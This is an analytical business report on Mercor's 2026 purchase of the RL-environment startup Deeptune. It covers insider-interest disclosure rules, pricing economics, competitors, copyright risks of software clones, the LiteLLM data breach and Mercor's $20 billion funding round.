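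The model share purchase agreement is stricter about suppliers. When a company sells new shares, it has to list any ownership interest that its directors, officers or employees have in a firm it does business with. Mercor's October 2025 round probably came too early for this requirement to cover Foody's stake. By the November 2026 round, Mercor owned Deeptune and Foody no longer had a stake, so only payments still owed to him would clearly have had to be listed.

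The models are only a starting point, and investors competing to invest in a company as popular as Mercor may have accepted weaker rights. Where such rights exist, they can matter even if Section 144 protects a deal. The Delaware Code preserves claims that a company broke its own certificate or bylaws, so a purchase that skipped a required vote of preferred shareholders could still be challenged. Investors could also sue for breach of contract.

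### What Mercor can keep private, and what a listing would reveal

Mercor does not have to publish these contracts, its board minutes or the price it paid for Deeptune. US disclosure rules mostly apply to companies that list their shares or have very many shareholders. Investors usually receive financial statements but promise to keep them confidential.

Mercor's certificate of incorporation should be public, since Delaware keeps these certificates on file and sells copies to anyone. It would show whether the founders' shares carry extra votes, which decisions the investors can veto and whether the company has waived any business opportunities, but not what the board knew about Deeptune.

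The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) gives Mercor shareholders with a proper purpose access to board minutes, the papers directors received before a decision and directors' independence questionnaires. The shareholder must make the demand under oath and describe the purpose and the records precisely, and the company can insist on confidentiality. Employees who own shares have this right too, although startups often ask them to waive it. A shareholder could use this right to learn the answer to The Next Web's question without it ever becoming public.

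Mercor would have to disclose more about the deal if it went public. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require a company going public to describe transactions of more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive or an owner of more than 5% had a material interest. The company must name the person and give the approximate value of the transaction and of that person's interest in it. For Deeptune, those figures would be the purchase price and Foody's proceeds.

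The rule has an exception that might apply to Foody. An insider does not have an indirect material interest in a deal if the interest comes only from owning less than 10% of the other company. Mercor therefore probably would not have to disclose its orders from Deeptune. It is less clear that the exception covers the purchase, because Mercor paid Foody himself, which looks like a direct interest. Mercor would probably disclose the purchase anyway, since Foody has already talked about his stake and leaving it out would attract more attention than the figure would.

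The disclosure in a company's first prospectus covers its last three full financial years and the current year to date. If Mercor uses calendar years and the rules stay the same, its prospectus would have to cover 2026 if filed in 2029 but not if filed in 2030. Delaware generally allows about three years to sue over an executive's breach of duty, and longer if someone concealed the facts. A prospectus filed after July 2029 could therefore reveal Foody's proceeds too late for most shareholders to challenge them.

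## What Mercor wanted Deeptune for, and what followed to December 2026

Mercor said it bought Deeptune because it had the experts but lacked the software. In the July announcement, Foody called Deeptune's platform "the missing piece". A lab that bought a thousand accounting tasks from Mercor still needed an accounting program to run them in. If Mercor owned the program too, it could sell the lab both together, ready for training.

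Foody also promised ordinary companies a single supplier that would build the environment, provide the experts and judge whether an agent was ready for work. That would be convenient for the customer, but Mercor would be grading agents it had helped to train, and it could sell more training each time an agent failed.

Owning Deeptune let Mercor decide what the startup's engineers built next and whether Mercor's competitors could buy the results. Mercor could have got the software alone by remaining a customer. It also gained about 20 people with scarce experience. TechBriefly (2025) reported that Mechanize, a startup that builds environments for coding agents, was offering engineers up to $500,000 a year. At $170 million, the low end of the price estimate given earlier, Mercor would have paid about $8.5 million per Deeptune employee. Foody may not have thought that extravagant. Podcast Digest's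 *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility* (2026), a summary of his June interview on the podcast 20VC, reports him saying that very good AI researchers often cost tens of millions of dollars in shares a year.

### What Mercor charges

Mercor had mostly stopped selling experts' time by the hour before it bought Deeptune. In his Sequoia Capital talk, Foody said the company still did a little hourly business, which was how Harvey, a maker of AI software for lawyers, became a customer. Most customers now pay by the task. Prices run from $50 to $10,000, and Foody gave $2,000 as an example for a legal task. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500, and Mercor adds a margin that depends on how unusual the task is.

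Mercor also sells ready-made datasets, which it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars building. These can be much more profitable than data sold to a single lab, because several labs buy the same dataset. If a task costs $1,500 to write and one lab buys it for $2,000, Mercor keeps $500. If five labs each pay $1,000 for it, Mercor keeps $3,500.

The cost of an application copy per task also depends on how many tasks reuse it. Suppose a good copy of Salesforce costs Mercor $300,000. It adds $30 to the cost of each task if 10,000 tasks use it, which is trivial next to the expert's pay, but $6,000 if only 50 do. A team that can copy programs cheaply is therefore most valuable for specialised software that few tasks need. This fits Foody's claim that the two companies together could cover far more industries and jobs than either could alone.

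Foody's figure for volume is harder to believe at these prices. He said certain frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month, which would cost $100 million at $2,000 each. All of Mercor's customers together paid an average of about $102 million a month in the first half of 2026, based on figures in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Either such orders consist mostly of cheap tasks, since 50,000 tasks at $500 each would cost a more plausible $25 million, or he was describing an exceptional month.

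### Sepal AI

Before buying Deeptune, Mercor acquired another environment company, Sepal AI. It had done so by 6 February 2026, according to *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026), a notice from Orrick, the law firm that advised Mercor. Sepal made training data, benchmarks and RL environments for the labs. Mercor said that Sepal would strengthen its work on long, complex tasks, so it may have wanted Sepal more for research and difficult problems than for copies of office software. Still, Mercor was generous in calling Deeptune "the missing piece", since it had bought another builder of environments five months earlier.

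The date also matters for Foody's investment, because Mercor had just bought a company in Deeptune's field when the March round was announced. Lupo and Andreessen Horowitz could easily have guessed that Mercor might want another, even if Foody never told them.

### Could the labs do without Deeptune?

Jennifer Li, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said in TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* that all the big labs were already building environments themselves. She added that the work was complex enough for them to look at outside suppliers as well. Her firm led Deeptune's funding round about six months later.

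When someone at the Sequoia Capital event asked what companies should build for themselves, Foody replied that a supplier with an existing platform and a network of experts has economies of scale. This argument is more convincing for experts than for software. Recruiting thousands of lawyers and accountants for a few weeks each would be a burden for a lab, but it already has excellent programmers and AI models that write code. A lab could therefore replace Deeptune's half of an environment, the software, more easily than Mercor's half, the experts.

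It is also unclear how much the labs spend on outside environments. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion in a year, but Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* put its actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, and projected that lab spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If Anthropic started at $50 million, it would then spend $150 million to $250 million. Split equally among more than a dozen suppliers, that might come to $12 million to $20 million each, which would be a good contract for a company of 20 people but small next to what Mercor bills for expert work. Deeptune was probably worth more to Mercor as a way to sell more tasks than as a software business.

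Foody had said on the podcast that 2026 was the year of getting a model to "clone Slack end to end", and that models would be able to do this within 12 months. He predicted that a company paying a million dollars a year for a program would then realise it could tell Claude to copy it. Five weeks later he announced that Mercor was buying Deeptune, which made imitations of Slack. Mercor was well placed to make its own copies, because by June it was spending more on AI models for its internal agents than on its employees.

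Besides behaving like Slack, a training copy must return to its starting state on command, run in hundreds of instances at once and contain believable messages. But models will probably learn to build that too, so these requirements protect Deeptune only for a while.

The best argument for buying Deeptune anyway is that it saved Mercor time. The labs wanted environments in 2026, and Deeptune already had a stock of copies and a team that knew how to make more. Cheap copying would also hurt Mercor less than it would have hurt Deeptune alone, because Mercor could still charge for tasks and would spend less on the software they run in. Even so, Mercor may have paid a high price for software that would soon be cheap to copy.

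Foody also expects environments to become more demanding. In the Sequoia Capital talk, he predicted tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours, and simulated colleagues for the agent to work with. Most people tell him that 60 or 70% of their tasks involve other people, but he guesses that only about 1% of tests measure how well a model deals with others. An agent that has to renegotiate a deadline over several weeks needs a working chat program, a calendar and colleagues who remember what it promised them. Building all this would give Deeptune's engineers plenty of work even if a model could copy Slack in an afternoon.

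Free collections such as CUA-Gym are a smaller threat. Fleet, a specialist supplier of environments, has also published environment libraries and a program that generates coding tasks, according to Sacra, which researches private companies for investors. Every lab can use a free collection, so none gains an advantage from it, and models learn very little from its tasks once they pass nearly all of them. Free environments may still push down the price of simple ones, which could be much of what Deeptune had.

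Foody's answer to a question about AI-generated data was again a better argument for Mercor's experts than for Deeptune's software, because it didn't imply that people must build the software. He argued that a model can't reliably write the criteria for marking its own mistakes, because it might get half of them right and half wrong. He made exceptions for some coding tasks and for cybersecurity, where one agent can attack a system while another defends it.

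### Rivals and Deeptune's other customers

Deeptune probably helped Mercor keep up with its largest competitors more than it set Mercor apart, because they were already combining large networks of experts with good simulations. Sacra reports that Surge AI has published simulated companies with thousands of entities and scoring criteria written by experts, and that Surge works directly with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Turing sells training gyms along with its data, and Scale had moved into environments by September 2025. Futurum Group's *Mercor’s Acquisition of Deeptune* argues, by contrast, that most competitors have only the experts or the simulations, and that Mercor now has both.

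Foody told Lazarus that Mercor was already the market leader in RL environments. That claim is hard to reconcile with Mercor needing Deeptune's software, but he may have been counting environments that Mercor assembled from other companies' software, including Deeptune's.

A stronger argument for the purchase is that Mercor already sold to the labs. Sacra's *Labor and Distribution Edge over Fleet* estimates Fleet's annualised revenue at $60 million in April 2026, about 3% of Mercor's run rate two months later. Most of Mercor's billings are for expert work, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in revenue from environments. But a supplier with large existing contracts with the labs can add software to the next order, while a small specialist has to win each customer separately.

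Some of Deeptune's customers may not have wanted to buy from Mercor. Mercor does not belong to a lab, so the labs had less reason to leave than OpenAI and Google had when Meta bought into Scale. Data companies that compete with Mercor had more reason to leave than the labs did. If Surge or Turing bought from Deeptune, as Mercor itself had, they would now have to pay a direct rival and let it see what they were building.

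Foody said Mercor gives critical customers their own teams, which work for nobody else and produce data that the customer owns. This should stop one lab's tasks from reaching another. It would not necessarily reassure a rival data company, which would also worry about prices and whether Mercor would put its own orders first.

### Copying commercial software

Foody calls the applications in Mercor's environments "high-fidelity clones" of products including Salesforce, ServiceNow and Microsoft 365. The owners of those products might object, but no software company appears to have sued Mercor or Deeptune over a copy. It is uncertain how a court would treat such a copy.

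US copyright law protects a program's code and its original text and artwork, but generally not what the program does. In 1995 a federal appeals court let Borland reproduce the menu commands of Lotus 1-2-3, then a leading spreadsheet. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled that Google had made fair use of about 11,500 lines of Java code, which programmers used to call ready-made functions. If Deeptune's engineers wrote their own code to reproduce the way Salesforce behaves, their legal risk was probably fairly low. Copying Salesforce's icons, help pages or exact screen designs would be riskier.

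Contracts may be the bigger danger. Software companies often forbid customers from using a product to build a similar one, and an engineer who wants to copy Salesforce closely will probably need an account. Trademark law might also apply if a copy displays the real name and logo, though an AI lab that orders a copy is unlikely to mistake it for the original.

A training copy does not replace Salesforce for a business that needs to track its customers, so the direct commercial harm is small. The indirect harm could be larger, because many software companies charge per user and an agent trained on a copy might do the work of several paying users. Mercor is also a more tempting target than Deeptune was, since Foody said in June that it had more than $500 million in cash. That sum makes an all-cash purchase of Deeptune more plausible than Mercor's October 2025 funding round alone would.

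Salesforce, which owns Slack, invested in Mercor in November. Deeptune had imitated both Slack and Salesforce's own software, among other programs. Salesforce may have decided that it gains when agents use its software well. Neither company has said that the investment came with a licence, but Salesforce now has less reason to sue. Microsoft and ServiceNow are not among the investors Mercor named.

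### The data breach and Meta's pause

Mercor bought Deeptune while still dealing with the March breach through LiteLLM. It had confirmed the breach by 2 April (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A class action filed in California that month alleged that the stolen data included tax and banking records, passport scans, interview recordings and facial biometrics. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the lawsuit affected more than 40,000 people.

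The labs were worried about their training methods, because Mercor's files may have revealed what a lab was asking experts to write and how it scored the answers, which would be very useful to a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, and Meta stopped working with Mercor. The purchase of Deeptune made security even more important, because someone who stole a complete environment would get the tasks, verifiers and software together. They could see what a lab was trying to teach its next model and use the environment to train their own.

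Meta's pause in work with Mercor may never have ended. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) attributed news of the pause to WIRED in early April. On 22 July the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, summarising The Information's reporting, said that Meta had still not resumed work (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). The Information does not name Meta among the top customers that Mercor listed for potential investors. Meta could manage without Mercor more easily than most customers, since it owns nearly half of Scale.

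On 9 July, however, Foody told Lazarus that every frontier lab had expanded its work with Mercor since the breach, and that all of the "Mag Seven" except Tesla were customers. The Mag Seven are seven large American technology companies, including Meta. Meta may have quietly returned, or Foody may have counted it as a customer even though it had suspended its orders. He may also not have regarded Meta as a frontier lab. No later report says that Meta came back.

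The claim is almost certainly true of the labs as a group. Makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. The remaining 9% was about $55 million, far too little to explain the growth since the breach.

That growth is weaker evidence of loyalty, because the labs were buying more from other suppliers too. The Information reported that annualised gross revenue from AI training at Handshake, a graduate job site that now also supplies experts, rose from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion later in the year. Mercor may have lost some orders because of the breach, even as its total sales rose.

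### The $2 billion run rate

At a run rate of $2 billion, customers were paying Mercor about $167 million a month in June. According to financial documents that The Information saw, gross revenue for the first half was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025.

These figures only roughly fit Foody's statement that the run rate had doubled from $1 billion in four months. If Mercor billed $83 million in both January and February and then grew steadily to $167 million in June, its half-year total would have been about $690 million. The actual total was 11% lower, so Mercor probably either started the year below a $1 billion run rate or had an unusually strong June.

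The Next Web estimates Mercor's annual net revenue at $600 million to $800 million, so a $20 billion valuation is 25 to 33 times that revenue. The Chinese summary gives more precise margins from the same documents, of 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. It also reports Mercor's forecast that the run rate would reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year.

| Gross run rate | Share Mercor keeps | Net revenue a year | $20 billion as a multiple |
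|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion (June 2026) | 30% | $600 million | 33 |
| $2 billion (June 2026) | 33% | $660 million | 30 |
| $2 billion (June 2026) | 40% | $800 million | 25 |
| $2.8 billion (forecast for December 2026) | 33% | $924 million | 22 |

Mercor told investors that it expected to keep 46% of revenue in 2027 and 56% in 2030, which would require the experts' share to fall below half. Mercor could reduce that share by selling more datasets and software, which it can sell repeatedly without paying an expert each time.

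Deeptune fits that plan. On billings of $2 billion, raising the margin from 33% to 46% would be worth $260 million a year. If Deeptune's software accounted for a tenth of that improvement, it would add $26 million a year and repay a $170 million purchase price in about six and a half years. Repayment would take less time if sales rose, but could take longer if application copies became cheaper.

### The November funding round and the turn to ordinary companies

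Mercor announced its Series D on 10 November 2026, raising $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. In July it had reportedly planned to raise $500 million. Some of the money went to employees who sold shares, so less than $750 million went into the business. Mercor did not name a lead investor, as Riley noted.

Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom invested alongside venture firms and funds managed by affiliates of the investment company Apollo. Nvidia is also a customer that Mercor helps to develop open models, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*. A customer may accept a high share price to secure a supplier, so Nvidia's investment is weaker evidence of Mercor's value than a purely financial investor's. But the financial investors accepted the $20 billion valuation too.

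The round is poor evidence about the Deeptune purchase. Mercor reportedly had an offer at $20 billion by the day it announced the purchase, before Deeptune's team could have achieved anything at Mercor. Even at $430 million, the top of the earlier estimate, Deeptune would be about 2% of the valuation. The investors were mainly betting on Mercor's growth and probably would have paid much the same without Deeptune.

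Mercor said it would use the money to sell to companies outside the AI industry. Its dependence on the labs was a weakness, because losing OpenAI or Anthropic to a rival would take away a large part of its revenue. Mercor plans to test AI agents on a customer's own work, then train a model to do that work better. Hiremath said that a model can do well on a public benchmark and still fail on a particular company's systems and policies. Foody argued that a company can start from a capable open model and train it for a fraction of what a frontier lab spends.

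In its fundraising papers, Mercor listed Citi, Ramp and Blue Owl as customers. It forecast that AI startups and large companies together would bring in more revenue than the labs by 2028, and that the labs' share would fall below a third by 2030. At the pace of the first half of 2026, the labs were paying about $1.1 billion a year and other customers about $110 million. Even if the labs' spending stopped growing, revenue from other customers would have to increase tenfold to meet the 2028 forecast.

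Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, one of the new investors, expects demand to spread as open models become good enough for businesses to build on. Other customers already provided 9% of revenue in early 2026, but some of that came from AI startups rather than banks and other ordinary companies.

### Deeptune's work inside Mercor

In his November post, Foody presented Deeptune as part of this turn to ordinary companies. Mercor first tests agents on a customer's real work, which helps it find where practice in a realistic environment would improve them. He gave this as the reason for buying Deeptune. In July he had emphasized the labs more, though he also mentioned other businesses.

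Ordinary companies may be harder for Deeptune to serve than the labs. A bank's version of Salesforce has its own fields, approval rules and links to other systems, so Mercor would have to adapt its copy for each bank and spread the cost over far fewer tasks than a lab would buy. Salesforce also sells its customers test versions of their own setup, called sandboxes, and an agent might be able to practise in one of those instead. Deeptune's copies would be more useful when training needs hundreds of attempts at once or when the original program is hard to reset.

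Riley reported that Mercor uses Deeptune's software for part of the post-training it does for these customers. This is the clearest public evidence that Mercor uses what it bought. He did not say how many customers use the software or how much it improves their agents.

No product, benchmark result or research paper credited to Deeptune's team appears to have come out between the July announcement and early December. In November, Mercor's website listed benchmarks, ready-made data, services for businesses and a robotics section, but nothing under Deeptune's name. Mercor published a training run in September, but the trained models could do most of the work without any application tools, so little can be learned about Deeptune from the result.

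The lack of published results may only reflect secrecy, since labs rarely let suppliers describe their work. But Mercor often publishes results from its own training runs, so it could have tested Deeptune's copies on tasks that don't belong to a customer and published those results. Mercor may also have needed more time. If the purchase closed in August, the Deeptune team had been there for less than four months by early December. Futurum Group suggested watching whether Mercor released a combined data and simulation product within two quarters, or by about January 2027.
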